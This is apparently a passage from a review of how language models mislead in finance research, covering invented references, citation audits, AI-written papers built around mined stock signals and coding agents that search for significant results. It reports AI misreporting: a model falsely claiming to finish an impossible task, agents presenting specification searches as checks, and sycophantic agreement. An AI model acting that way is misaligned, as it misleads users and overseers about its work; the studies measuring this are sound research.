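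The newest of these measurements comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model in September. OpenAI gave models tasks that normally require a web search, made the search tool unavailable, and counted how often the final answer omitted that fact. At the highest reasoning setting, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol omitted it ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

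These tests mostly cover cases where material or tools are missing altogether. A filing that breaks off before the cash flow statement may be a harder case, because the model has real text to summarise and the gap is less obvious.

### Polish as a sign of care

Before chatbots, a professional-looking report took work. An analyst who put five years of margins in a table had probably opened the filings, so a reader could reasonably treat the table as a sign of care. A chatbot can produce the same table whether or not it has the filings. Readers could also recognize careless writers by their typos and muddled sentences, but training removes these mistakes more thoroughly than any others.

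Specific detail can mislead in the same way. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what the abbreviation PGGB stands for, and all three gave wrong answers. Claude identified it as the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund" and described it as a closed-end fund traded on the New York Stock Exchange. A knowledgeable person might mention the type of fund and the exchange, so these details make the invention more credible.

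A chatbot may also reinforce a reader's existing opinion. *A practical risk framework for large language model use*, a guide for life scientists, warns that training models to be helpful also makes them tend to agree with users, especially when researchers present an interpretation and ask for feedback. An investor who already likes a share could receive a well-written argument for buying it and mistake it for a second opinion.

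It is uncertain how much polish alone sways readers of financial text. Shao's idea is that fluency makes false output more persuasive, but this still needs testing, and the 2023 experiment can't settle it. A proper test would give randomly chosen analysts either a polished or a rough version of the same report, with the same planted errors, and compare how many errors each group found and how much each trusted the conclusions.

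Many benchmarks use a language model to mark answers, and Kalai and colleagues note that these graders sometimes accept long answers that are wrong, even in mathematics. A developer who relies on such grades may therefore reward length and presentation over accuracy, though these grading errors don't show how an analyst would react.

### Fewer errors, but also fewer answers

Recent models have improved most clearly at admitting that a file or tool is missing. They also make fewer factual errors. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which users had reported mistakes by earlier models, and found substantially fewer errors than with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI chose these conversations because they tend to provoke hallucination, so the error rates don't apply to everyday use. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But progress hasn't been steady. In an outside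 test that Hetzscholdt cites, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

One way to reduce errors is to make the model abstain more often, but critics object that this can make it less useful, a concern noted in Particle.news' *OpenAI Says Guess-Rewarding Evaluations Drive AI Hallucinations, Proposes Scoring Fix*. As an extreme example, the 2025 paper describes a system that never hallucinates because it combines a calculator with a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Anyone could build such a system, but few analysts would pay for it.

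A February 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues allows a rough estimate of this downside. They gave the SimpleQA questions to four models. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Their paper reports accuracy and a net score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the error rate is accuracy minus the net score.

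| Model | Right, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The objection is fair, since every model lost some right answers, but each avoided more wrong answers than it lost right ones. Gemini 3 Pro had the worst ratio, losing 10 right answers and avoiding 19 wrong ones per hundred questions. Even for that model, the check is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. This condition is easily met for a company's cash flow, because an analyst who gets no answer can look the figure up in the filing, while one who gets a wrong answer may build a valuation on it. The objection is stronger for brainstorming, where a bad idea does little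 harm and a cautious model may hold back a good one.

Asking a model to be careful helps less than users might hope. The team repeated the test with the scoring rule written into each question. The models abstained more often when "I don't know" earned 75% of the credit for a right answer, which has the same effect as a penalty of 3 for a wrong one. But without the consistency check, all four still gave so many wrong answers that they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

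## Invented references in finance and economics

A language model's guesses are easier to catch in a reference list than in most other text, because a reference to a finance article combines at least four facts (authors, title, journal and year) that anyone can look up in a public database. Researchers have therefore been able to count invented references on a scale that would be impractical for invented cash flows, first by prompting chatbots and later by searching the reference lists of posted or published papers.

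### How a false reference comes together

Without a search tool, a model writes a reference one token at a time, like any other text. If a user asks for papers on cyberattacks against banks, the model may start with the surname of an economist who often writes about banking risk. That name makes a title containing "cyber risk" and "financial stability" likely, the title makes a banking journal likely, and the topic makes a recent year likely. The model does not look up whether the economist wrote such a paper.

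Generated references are often partly correct. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, examined 7,581 generated references that led to real medical papers. The journal was correct in 97.1% of them and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only about half. In the incorrect lists, the first author was usually right and the model had invented the co-authors. This is probably because other papers mention a work by its first author, followed by "et al.", so the training texts repeat that name far more often than the rest.

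A partly wrong reference can pass a quick check more easily than a wholly invented title, which fails at the first search. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of research on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the right conference but the wrong authors. The listed authors were all prominent in the field, so their names would have reassured a specialist. Topaz and colleagues also found correct titles paired with identifiers for unrelated papers, including an immunotherapy title with an identifier for an economics paper. A reader who only searched for the title, or only checked that the link worked, would miss the error.

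The harm depends on which part of the reference is wrong. A reader can still find the right article from a real title with false co-authors, but not from an invented title with real authors. Even people who know the risk can miss such references. In *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, an interview for a Chinese business newspaper, Topaz told Lin (2026) that a chatbot had added an invented reference to a commentary he was using it to polish. He had checked the references himself without catching it, and the journal's editor questioned it.

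### The early counts

In *ChatGPT Hallucinates Non-existent Citations*, Buchanan, Hill and Shapoval (2024) wrote prompts for every topic in the *Journal of Economic Literature* classification, which covers all of economics. More than 30% of the references from GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, did not exist. Buchanan reported in *GPT-4 Generates Fake Citations* that GPT-4 did slightly better several months later, with over 20% fake. The prompts had three levels of detail, and at the narrowest level only 57% of GPT-4's references were real. This would be expected if models mostly invent facts they have rarely seen, since niche topics have less training text. Buchanan expected developers to fix the problem quickly because the errors were easy to catch.

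Erdem, Hassett and Egriboyun (2024), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Chatbots in Financial Literature*, looked at finance alone. In August and September 2024 they asked three chatbots for ten journal articles on each of 15 topics, which gave 150 references per chatbot. They checked the title, authors, journal and year of each one and scored it in two ways. If $m$ of the four parts are wrong, the scores are

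$$s^{(1)}=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } m\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{if } m=0\end{cases}\qquad\text{and}\qquad s^{(2)}=\frac{m}{4}$$

A real article cited with the wrong year therefore scores 1 on the strict rule and 0.25 on the graded rule, while an invented article by invented authors scores 1 on both.

| Chatbot | Strict rule | Graded rule | Strict rule, old topics | Strict rule, new topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
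| ChatGPT-4o | 20.0% | 10.8% | 11.3% | 30.0% |
| o1-preview | 21.3% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 37.1% |
| Gemini Advanced | 76.7% | 52.7% | 72.5% | 81.4% |

Dividing the graded rate by the strict rate gives the average share of a faulty reference that was wrong. This was just over two of its four parts for the two OpenAI models and about 2.7 for Gemini. The strict rates therefore do not measure how often the cited papers did not exist, and they are not directly comparable with the figures from Buchanan and colleagues.

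Erdem and colleagues called a topic new if the real papers the chatbots cited on it averaged less than ten years old. All three chatbots did worse on the seven new topics than on the eight old ones. On financial incentives, an old topic, none of them made an error. On cybersecurity in financial services, each OpenAI model got eight of its ten references wrong and Gemini got all ten wrong. But under the strict rule, the difference between new and old topics is statistically significant only for o1-preview (p = 0.04). The p-value for ChatGPT-4o is 0.14. Gemini did so badly on old topics that it had little room to do worse on new ones.

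The overall rates are also less certain than they look. The published margin for ChatGPT-4o, 6.4 percentage points either way, was calculated as if the 150 references were independent, but errors cluster by topic, with 8 of the 30 faulty references coming from the cybersecurity list. The margin calculated from the 15 topic averages is about 12 points, so the rate on similar topics could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 32%.

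### Web search and newer models

GPT-4o still invented references when it could search the web for papers before citing them. Buchanan's team reran its prompts in April 2025 with search switched on. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs*, a post on Economist Writing Every Day, the blog where Buchanan writes, reports that at least a third of the references were not real. The prompts asked for published papers, but the model also cited weaker sources such as the investing website Investopedia.

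One user of X objected that the team had tested only GPT-4o, which the user rarely used. In *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025), Buchanan predicts that people will increasingly blame such errors on users for choosing the wrong model or giving it the wrong task. The journal version, *LLM Hallucination of Citations in Economics Persists With Web-Enabled Models* (2026), partly addresses the objection by adding DeepSeek V3 and GPT-5.1 with web search. According to its abstract, the web-enabled models do better than their predecessors, but their error rates are still high for scholarly use.

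An experiment outside finance helps explain why models with web search still get references wrong. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave three models with web search (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash) the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for the full references. The models got 83.6% of fields right, such as the year, the page numbers or the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication), but only 50.9% of the references were entirely correct. Most of the faulty fields were missing, while 1.8% of all fields were invented and 1.0% belonged to a different paper.

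More references were fully correct than the roughly 23% expected if errors in each field were independent, because errors cluster. When a model gets the authors or the year wrong, the journal and the identifier are usually wrong too, as if it had swapped in another paper's record. Accuracy per field was 92.7% for famous papers and 65.0% for papers from 2025 and 2026. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that the models still rely heavily on memory, because fame would have mattered much less if the models had just copied what they found. For finance, this suggests that a reference to a classic asset-pricing article is more likely to be accurate than one to last month's working paper.

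Tests of 2026 models without search give mixed results, partly because the tasks differ. Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026), in *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, gave GPT-5.5 the titles and abstracts of 1,000 published papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each. Software matched 78.3% of the references to a database record at low reasoning effort and 84.8% at high effort. The share with no acceptable match fell from 12.4% to 6.8%, and the rest were possible matches. A reference with no match may still be real, so the unmatched shares are not rates of invention. The task was probably easier because the 1,000 papers appeared in well-ranked journals between 1999 and 2021.

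In a harder test, Topaz and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 medical passages and asked 26 models to supply it. The five models released in 2026 invented a reference in 35.3% of their answers and got every field right in only 31.8%. These passages may be unusually likely to lead models to invent references, because 50 of them contained an invented reference when they were published. GPT-5.5 named a real paper with a working identifier 75.8% of the time, but got every field right in only 48.1% of its answers. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests. When it did answer, it invented a reference 21.3% of the time.

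Requiring more references does not make them reliable. For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) had four systems, including Gemini 3 and ChatGPT 5.1, write 36 academic-style documents. Stricter citation requirements were associated with more invalid references, while looser prompts more often led to unsupported claims. In *Artificial Intelligence Hallucinations in Urban Economics*, a small student study by Gutierrez, Lobodzinski and colleagues, the first reference was reliable in all 15 trials, but later references were less accurate. A model may list the best-known paper first and then run short of papers it can cite correctly.

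Models almost never invent references when they only have to choose from records in the prompt. In *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026), the average share of citations that matched none of the supplied records was 1.2% or less for every model.

### The audit of 111 million references

None of these tests measures how many invented references end up in the papers researchers read. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) searched 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025 for invented references. The papers came from PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical articles, and from three preprint servers, where authors post work before journal publication: arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and the Social Science Research Network (SSRN), where economists and finance researchers post many of their working papers.

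The team's software extracted the title from each reference and searched for similar titles in two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were not academic works or had titles that the software had cut in the wrong place. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed the non-academic items, which lowered the unmatched share to 2.33%. GPT-4o-mini then re-extracted the remaining titles, and a second search lowered the share to 1.54%. The team searched Google Scholar for the references that were still unmatched and accepted a reference if there was a clear match or several papers had cited a work with the same title.

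Some real works still fail all these steps, for instance because no database lists them. The team therefore didn't count every unmatched reference as an invention. The unmatched share had been fairly stable until late 2022, before many researchers used chatbots, and Zhao and colleagues took that level as the normal rate of error. They attribute only the excess above it to language models. The steepest growth began in mid-2024, and by August 2025 the excess had reached these levels:

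| Collection | Excess share of references | Estimated number in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |

If the trend continued to December, the four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. SSRN has by far the highest rate, roughly one reference in 52. But SSRN also hosts papers in law, the humanities and other social sciences, and the audit has no separate rate for finance.

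The method estimates how common invented references are in a large body of papers, but can't tell which references are invented. Let $u_0$ be the unmatched share before 2023 and $u_t$ the share in a later month. The estimated share of invented references, $h_t$, and the probability $p_t$ that a given unmatched reference is an invention are then

$$h_t=u_t-u_0\qquad\text{and}\qquad p_t=\frac{u_t-u_0}{u_t}$$

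Suppose the share of references with no match is normally 1% and later rises to 2.91%. Of 10,000 later references, 291 would have no match. About 191 of those are probably invented and 100 are ordinary matching failures, but the calculation doesn't show which are which. Each unmatched reference has a 66% chance of being invented, so an editor who treated all 291 as fakes would be wrong about roughly 100 of them.

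The estimate assumes that ordinary failures stayed at their old level. If authors had also begun to cite more reports that no database covers, some of the excess would have nothing to do with chatbots. Zhao and colleagues offer indirect evidence against this, finding that invented references are more common in arXiv subfields and individual papers where the writing shows more signs of AI use. The correlation across subfields is 0.44, which supports their explanation but does not prove it.

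Other features of the method make the estimate too low. The method compares only titles, so a real title with false authors counts as a match. And once several papers have copied the same invented reference, the Google Scholar step may wrongly match it.

In an earlier audit of PubMed Central, Topaz's team instead identified individual fakes. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits, reports that the team found an invented reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and in one in 277 by early 2026. According to Lin's interview, the rate in early 2026 was 56.9 invented references per 10,000 papers. At about 51 references per paper, Zhao's 0.27% implies nearly 1,400 per 10,000. Some of this gap reflects caution, since a team that accuses individual papers has to leave out doubtful cases, and Topaz said false alarms were its main technical difficulty.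 Still, a more than twentyfold difference within one library means that neither figure is an exact rate. The two audits agree much better on the trend, a sharp rise since 2023.

In both audits, most affected papers contain only a few invented references. The vast majority in Topaz's audit had one or two, according to Fortune (2026). In Zhao's, the share of SSRN papers with up to a tenth of their references unmatched rose by 7.4 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 2.0 points. The latter share rose by only 0.1 points on arXiv, so SSRN seems to have more papers whose references are largely false. Before 2023, senior authors whose SSRN papers had invented references had published 73.2% less than senior authors of comparable papers. By 2025, their output had grown about threefold relative to that group, not counting any finance papers that software now mass-produces.

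### What screening and peer review let through

Zhao and colleagues examined 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected and found an invented-reference rate of 2.2% by August 2025, 4.5 times the rate in accepted manuscripts. The moderators don't audit reference lists, so they were probably reacting to other weaknesses in the same papers. But arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, so 78.8% of the invented references still appeared on the server.

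Journals did little better. The team found the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and 85.3% of the non-existent citations were still there. The figure may be somewhat too high if some of those citations are to real but obscure works, which a journal has no reason to remove. It also comes from biology, and finance journals may be stricter or laxer. But it isn't surprising, since referees seldom check every reference. Consultancies have the same problem. According to Hale (2026) in TechRadar, a KPMG report about AI contained many hallucinations.

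### From one in five to one in fifty

ChatGPT-4o got a fifth of its finance references wrong in 2024, while about one SSRN reference in fifty was an invention in 2025. Both figures can be right, because they describe different stages of the work. A prompting test counts everything a chatbot produces. A posted paper also contains references that the authors already knew, and the authors have had a chance to delete the false ones. Roughly,

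$$\text{invented share in papers}=c\times e\times k$$

where $c$ is the share of references that come from a chatbot, $e$ the share of those that are invented and $k$ the share of inventions that the authors keep. If a fifth of references come from chatbots, a fifth of those are invented and authors keep half of the inventions, the result is 2%. These inputs are only an illustration, since nobody has measured $c$ or $k$ for finance. They do show that a low rate in papers is compatible with a high rate in drafts.

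The gap is wider still because Erdem and colleagues counted a wrong year as an error, whereas Zhao and colleagues counted only titles that don't seem to exist. Zhao and colleagues regard the prompting tests as an upper bound on how many invented references reach the literature. But the tests are a better guide to a chatbot's unedited literature review, because no author has yet removed any errors from it.

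### Real papers that don't support the sentence

A reference can be correct in every field and still not support the claim it is cited for. Suppose a report states that automated warehouses raise retailers' profit margins and cites a real article, with the right authors and year, about accidents in warehouses. The reference would pass Erdem's four checks and Zhao's title search. In the terms of the Norvale example, the citation is accurate but doesn't ground the sentence.

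Topaz and colleagues checked whether references were real and correctly described, but not whether they supported the passage, so the 31.8% of answers they counted as fully correct may still cite irrelevant papers. Zhao and colleagues believe that real citations attached to claims they don't support are more common than invented titles and harder to detect. They have no count of such citations, because a database can confirm that a title exists but not that the article supports the claim.

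Search tools and supplied records could make real but less relevant references a more prominent problem. They give the model real papers to cite, so fewer references fail a lookup, and a reader who has learned to distrust missing papers may check less carefully once every link works. In finance, relevance is often a matter of degree. An article on US banks in the 1990s may be real, well known and on the right subject, yet provide little evidence about European lenders today. A reader has to open the article and see which banks and years it covers to notice that.

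## Papers written around mined stock-market results

A finance paper can mislead readers even when its references are real and its statistics are correct. This happens when the author finds a pattern in the data, makes up a theory to explain it, and presents the pattern as a successful test of the theory. Researchers call this HARKing, short for hypothesising after the results are known. Language models make it much easier, because they can write a plausible explanation for almost any result in minutes.

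### A theory that fits either result

Researchers who study stock prices often look for return predictors, also called signals. A signal is a number investors can calculate for each company in advance that separates stocks with higher later returns from stocks with lower ones. To test a signal on past data, a researcher ranks stocks by it, compares the later returns of the top and bottom groups, and checks whether the average gap is statistically significant.

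Suppose a researcher calculates 100 ratios from company accounts and finds that companies with a high rent bill per employee earned an extra 0.3% a month. The researcher then writes an introduction arguing that good offices attract talented staff, that investors overlook this, and that these companies should therefore earn higher returns. The paper presents the result as confirming that prediction. If the same companies had done worse, the researcher could have argued that expensive offices are a sign of wasteful managers. No result could have contradicted the theory, because the researcher would have written a different one to fit. The paper also leaves out the other 99 ratios. About five in every hundred would look significant even if none of them predicted anything.

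### From 31,460 signals to 380 papers

Robert Novy-Marx of the University of Rochester and Mihail Velikov of Penn State, both finance professors, automated this process to show how easy it had become. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2025), in *AI-Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, the first version of their study, started with 31,460 candidate signals. Each was either a ratio of two accounting items or the yearly change in one item divided by another. They removed duplicates, signals that covered too few stocks, and signals with less than 30 years of data or none for late 2023. That left 17,074 signals, which had to pass a series of tests:

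| Test (each signal must also pass all earlier ones) | Signals left | Share of 17,074 |
|---|---|---|
| Significant return gap between the top and bottom tenths of stocks | 7,102 | 41.6% |
| The same for the top and bottom fifths | 1,249 | 7.3% |
| Fifths defined by companies on the New York Stock Exchange | 808 | 4.7% |
| Larger companies count for more | 640 | 3.7% |
| Adjusted for six known factors | 183 | 1.1% |
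| Adjusted for the most similar published predictors | 96 | 0.6% |

The first test gives a tiny company the same weight as a giant one, so a signal can pass because of stocks that few funds could buy in quantity. The next three tests reduce this problem. The factor adjustment then checks whether a signal is just a known pattern under a new name. It uses a regression,

$$R_t=\alpha+\beta_1F_{1,t}+\dots+\beta_6F_{6,t}+\varepsilon_t$$

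where $R_t$ is the signal's return gap in month $t$ and the six $F$ terms are the returns on well-known patterns: the market as a whole, company size, cheapness, profitability, investment and recent price momentum. The term $\alpha$ is the average return that these patterns leave unexplained. If a signal merely picks out cheap stocks, the cheapness factor accounts for its return and $\alpha$ is close to zero. This step eliminated 457 of the 640 remaining signals.

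Ordinary code did all of this work, including the tables and a standard report on each surviving signal. GPT-3.5-turbo named each signal, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the introduction, data section and conclusion, but neither model chose signals or calculated statistics. Scripts then put the pieces into a template. The prompt for the introduction asked for about 300 words on the economic mechanisms behind the signal, followed by a summary of the results. The hypothesis therefore comes first in the finished paper, although Claude wrote it after the results existed. For each signal, Claude wrote three papers with different explanations, 288 papers in all. The data mining, testing and standard reports took about a day of computing, and the writing took minutes.

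Some of the signals' names have little to do with what they measure. "Inventory Efficiency Ratio" is the change in a company's common stock (a balance-sheet item) divided by its cost of goods sold. "Inventory Adjusted Cash Flow" is the same change divided by the money customers owe the company. Neither formula contains inventories, and the second doesn't contain cash flow either. The prompt for the introduction refers to the signal by name, so a misleading name can lead to a theory about something the signal doesn't measure.

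The final version, *Artificial Intelligence–Powered (Finance) Scholarship*, appeared in the *Journal of Economic Literature* in March 2026 and has 95 signals instead of 96. According to Penn State's *AI can mass-produce finance research papers indistinguishable from human work*, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote four papers for each signal, and the pipeline produced all 380 in roughly 12 hours. Novy-Marx and Velikov assigned a different type of theory to three of the four papers. One explains the return gap by the slow spread of information among investors, one by companies' production decisions, and one by the risks to people's consumption. They left the type of theory open for the fourth.

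These theories have different implications for an investor. The gap should shrink once investors pay attention if it exists because they are slow to notice information, but it can last if it is a reward for bearing risk. Each set of papers uses the same statistics to support all of these theories, so the statistics can't show which one is right.

The 2025 draft acknowledged that some citations were imaginary, mainly when the model cited specific or recent work, and described plans to count them and to check whether the hypotheses matched the results. The published version's abstract no longer mentions imaginary citations and gives no error rate or measure of quality. Penn State calls the papers nearly indistinguishable from human work but describes no test in which readers tried to tell them apart.

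### How many signals could pass by chance

Multiple testing, which already weakened the evidence from the 24 comparisons in the 2023 experiment, is a far bigger problem with 17,074 signals. At the usual 5% threshold, the expected number of passes if no signal were real is

$$0.05\times 17{,}074\approx 854$$

The first test had 7,102 passes. If its error rate is as intended, luck would account for at most about 12% of them on average, so most of the patterns in the first row of the table were probably real features of past returns. Many, however, were already known or depended on very small companies.

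The figure of 854 doesn't apply to the later rows, because a worthless signal would have to pass every test by luck. If the first four tests were independent, only about 0.1 worthless signals would pass them all ($17{,}074\times 0.05^4$). But the tests use the same returns, so a signal that passes one by luck is likely to pass the next. The true number is between 0.1 and 854, and the draft doesn't estimate it, so we don't know how many of the final 96 are flukes.

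The signals also overlap. The draft lists 95 of the 96. Of these, 37 divide the change in common stock by some other item, and 22 do the same with the change in long-term debt issuance, so well over half of the "new" predictors are variations on two measurements. If one of them succeeded by luck, the others most like it probably did too.

### When the hypothesis comes first

One remedy for HARKing is to have the model state its hypothesis before it sees the result. In *Can AI Do Financial Research?*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system that does this. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a list of 66 accounting items and 24 operations for combining them, such as ratios and growth rates. In each round the model proposed five signals, each with a formula, a predicted direction and an economic reason. Fixed code then tested them on US stock returns from 1963 to 2024, and the model used the results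 to propose five more. Seven rounds on each of eight pairs of themes, such as profitability and investment, produced 280 proposals.

Ten of the formulas failed to run. Of the other 270, 159 were significant in the predicted direction, 8 were significant in the wrong direction, and 103 were not significant. If none of the 270 had a real effect, only about seven would be significant in the predicted direction by chance. Many of the 159 were variations on the same idea, and 38 remained after tests for independent predictive value.

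Most of these 38 signals still resembled something known. Only 8 had a significant unexplained return after adjustment for five standard factors, and 6 after adjustment for six. Liu and colleagues also compared the signals with the most similar predictors in a library of 209 published ones. Of the 34 signals they could test, nine added significant information, six of them by a wide margin. Liu and colleagues conclude that about 6 to 9 signals survive the strictest filters, but not all of them passed every test. For example, the signal with the strongest result against published predictors, which combines a company's debt level with the growth of its property and equipment, had no significant return after the five-factor adjustment.

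In the first round, the model had no results from its own proposals. By the seventh, it had been given the results of up to 30 earlier proposals on the same theme pair, tested on the same returns. In one case it predicted that companies with more profit per dollar of research spending would earn higher returns. The test showed a strong effect in the opposite direction, so the model proposed that the amount of research spending mattered more and built a successful signal around that. It stated the new hypothesis before the new test, but based it on the old result.

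Repeated revision can make even a worthless signal look successful. Suppose a signal has no real predictive power but gets a test statistic of $t_1=2.5$ by luck. The model then proposes a variation whose returns have a correlation of $\rho=0.9$ with those of the original. On the same data, the test statistic of the variation approximately follows a normal distribution:

$$t_2\mid t_1\ \sim\ N\!\left(\rho\,t_1,\;1-\rho^2\right)=N(2.25,\;0.19)$$

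The variation's test statistic has about a 75% chance of exceeding the usual threshold of 1.96, compared with 2.5% for a worthless signal chosen without looking at any results. On new data, the variation's expected test statistic would be zero. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the success rate rose from 44% in the first round to 78% in the sixth. Some of that rise may reflect better economic reasoning, but a model that merely stayed close to its earlier successes would also improve.

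Liu and colleagues are open about this and call their method an "in-sample evolutionary search". Their stricter tests afterwards help but don't remove the problem. The Bonferroni correction raises the required test statistic from 1.96 to about 3.8 for the 365 signals tested in the whole study, and 24 of the 38 still pass. But it accounts only for the formulas that were tried, not those the model would have tried if earlier results had been different. Liu and colleagues also shuffled the data to see how often a signal would do as well by chance, and most of the 38 did well. But they shuffled the data only for finished formulas and did not rerun the search that had found them. The model may also have read about many of these patterns in training. Only data from outside the search, such as returns after 2024, could provide a clean test.

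### Agents that look for a significant result

Liu and colleagues' model could propose formulas but not change how the code tested them. A coding agent is a language model that writes and runs its own code, then uses the output to decide what to do next. It can also choose the specification of a statistical test, which includes the outcome, the sample and the control variables. An agent that tries several specifications and reports the most striking result has the same problem as the researcher with 100 ratios.

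Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, measured how often this happens. They simulated trials of an employment programme with 2,000 participants and 18 outcomes (nine measures, such as earnings and health, each taken twice). The programme had no effect on any of them. The prompt asked the agent for a "compelling, defensible finding" to motivate the team's next study. An honest test would give a significant result about 5% of the time, but the agents reported one far more often:

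| Model | Share of reports with a significant effect |
|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 98% |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54% |

Testing all 18 outcomes and reporting the best would produce a significant result about 60% of the time if the outcomes were independent ($1-0.95^{18}$). Reaching 98% would take about 76 independent attempts, so GPT-6-Luna probably also varied the subgroups or control variables. The individual analyses were sound: when the researchers took analyses that Luna had chosen and ran them on new data with no effect, about 5% were significant, as expected by chance. The error came entirely from using the same data to choose the analysis and to test it.

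An agent's own account of its work is a poor safeguard. Working with survey data about immigration and support for welfare, Luna described its extra regressions as a "breadth check", not a search for results, but then reported the outcome with the clearest negative estimate. Agents also tried to correct their p-values for the number of tests, but this failed because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on the data.

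Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that takes advantage of the fact that, unlike a human researcher, an agent can repeat its work from the beginning. They rerun it many times on random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. If it does so more often when the result looks good, they multiply the p-value:

$$p_{\text{corrected}}=\lambda\,p$$

Here $\lambda$ is the agent's probability of choosing the analysis when the result looks at least as good as the original, divided by its overall probability of choosing it. With data from a famous study of minimum wages and fast-food jobs, $\lambda$ was 1.72 for Luna, which raised the p-value from 0.025 to 0.043. In the simulated trials, the correction reduced Luna's rate of false findings from 98% to about 5%. But when the programme had a modest real effect, the corrected test detected it only 49% of the time,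 compared with 79% for a test chosen in advance.

The behaviour varies with the model and the task. In the minimum-wage study, Claude Sonnet 5.5 showed no sign of favouring significant results, even though it was asked for the most statistically compelling finding. In one run it wrote that choosing the smallest p-value from about 30 looks at the data "would overstate the evidence". Yet the same model reported effects in 74% of the simulated trials where no effect existed.

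Earlier in 2026, Miao, Pritchard and Zou had found in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* that assigning an agent an opinion could change its results. They told agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 to hold views for or against immigration, and the two groups tended to reach opposite conclusions from the same survey. Another AI model reviewed the analyses on this and three other topics and passed 86% of them. Human experts reviewed a sample of 40, and for 78% of these, most of the assigned experts found no major error. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced the effect with Sonnet 4.6, but it disappeared with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6-Luna. Luna is also the model with the 98% rate, so asking current models for a striking finding seems riskier than assigning them an opinion.

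The bias can also enter after the calculations. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, told two agents to select the results that best fitted a hypothesis about immigration. The number of Claude Code reports supporting the hypothesis rose from 2 of 20 to 18, though the agent's estimates barely changed. For OpenAI's Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. Claude Code ran on Opus 4.7 and Codex on GPT-5.5.

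None of these experiments used stock returns, but financial data offer at least as many choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and asked them to test six hypotheses about the market. Nobody asked the agents for a particular result, but their estimates of how fast trading volume had grown differed widely, and 95% of the variation came from whether they measured volume in dollars or in shares. Both measures are reasonable, but the fund's price rose over the decade, which pushes up the dollar figure. An author who wanted to report strong growth could choose dollars without making an error a reviewer could identify. The spread of estimates hardly changed after other AI agents reviewed the reports and the original agents revised them.

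### The human precedent and the problem of scale

Researchers explained results after the fact long before language models existed. Novy-Marx and Velikov give the example of Newton, who according to legend saw the apple fall before he had a theory of gravity. They add that reviewers and editors often ask for an "economic story" when a paper documents a new pattern, which encourages authors to add a theory they didn't start with. Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann, whom they cite, found that predictors from peer-reviewed papers kept about 50% of their predictive power outside the original data, about the same as predictors from data mining. The published theories apparently did little to separate lasting patterns from temporary ones. Liu and colleagues cite a replication by Hou, Xue and Zhang in which 65% of 452 published predictors failed under standard procedures.

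This is a good argument against treating every explanation written after the result as misconduct, and against assuming that the human literature sets a high standard. It doesn't justify presenting the explanation as a prediction. Newton's theory explained the tides and the motion of the planets as well as the falling apple. The theories in the 380 papers each had to fit only one result, which the model already had.

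The stronger reply concerns scale. A person who wants to publish a made-up theory has to spend weeks writing the paper, which limits how many such papers reviewers receive. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) describes what happens in a mathematical model when that limit disappears. If readers have a total amount of attention $A$ and checking one paper takes $\kappa$, they can check $A/\kappa$ papers. The number of papers, $N$, grows roughly in inverse proportion to the cost of writing one, so the share that anyone checks,

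$$\frac{A/\kappa}{N}$$

falls towards zero as writing becomes free. If reviewers can check 1,000 papers a year and submissions rise from 2,000 to 20,000, the share falls from 50% to 5%. Readers in the model then trust authors with strong reputations and ignore everyone else. That would undermine Dowling and Lucey's hope that cheap chatbots would help researchers without wealthy universities behind them, since those researchers could write more papers but would find fewer readers.

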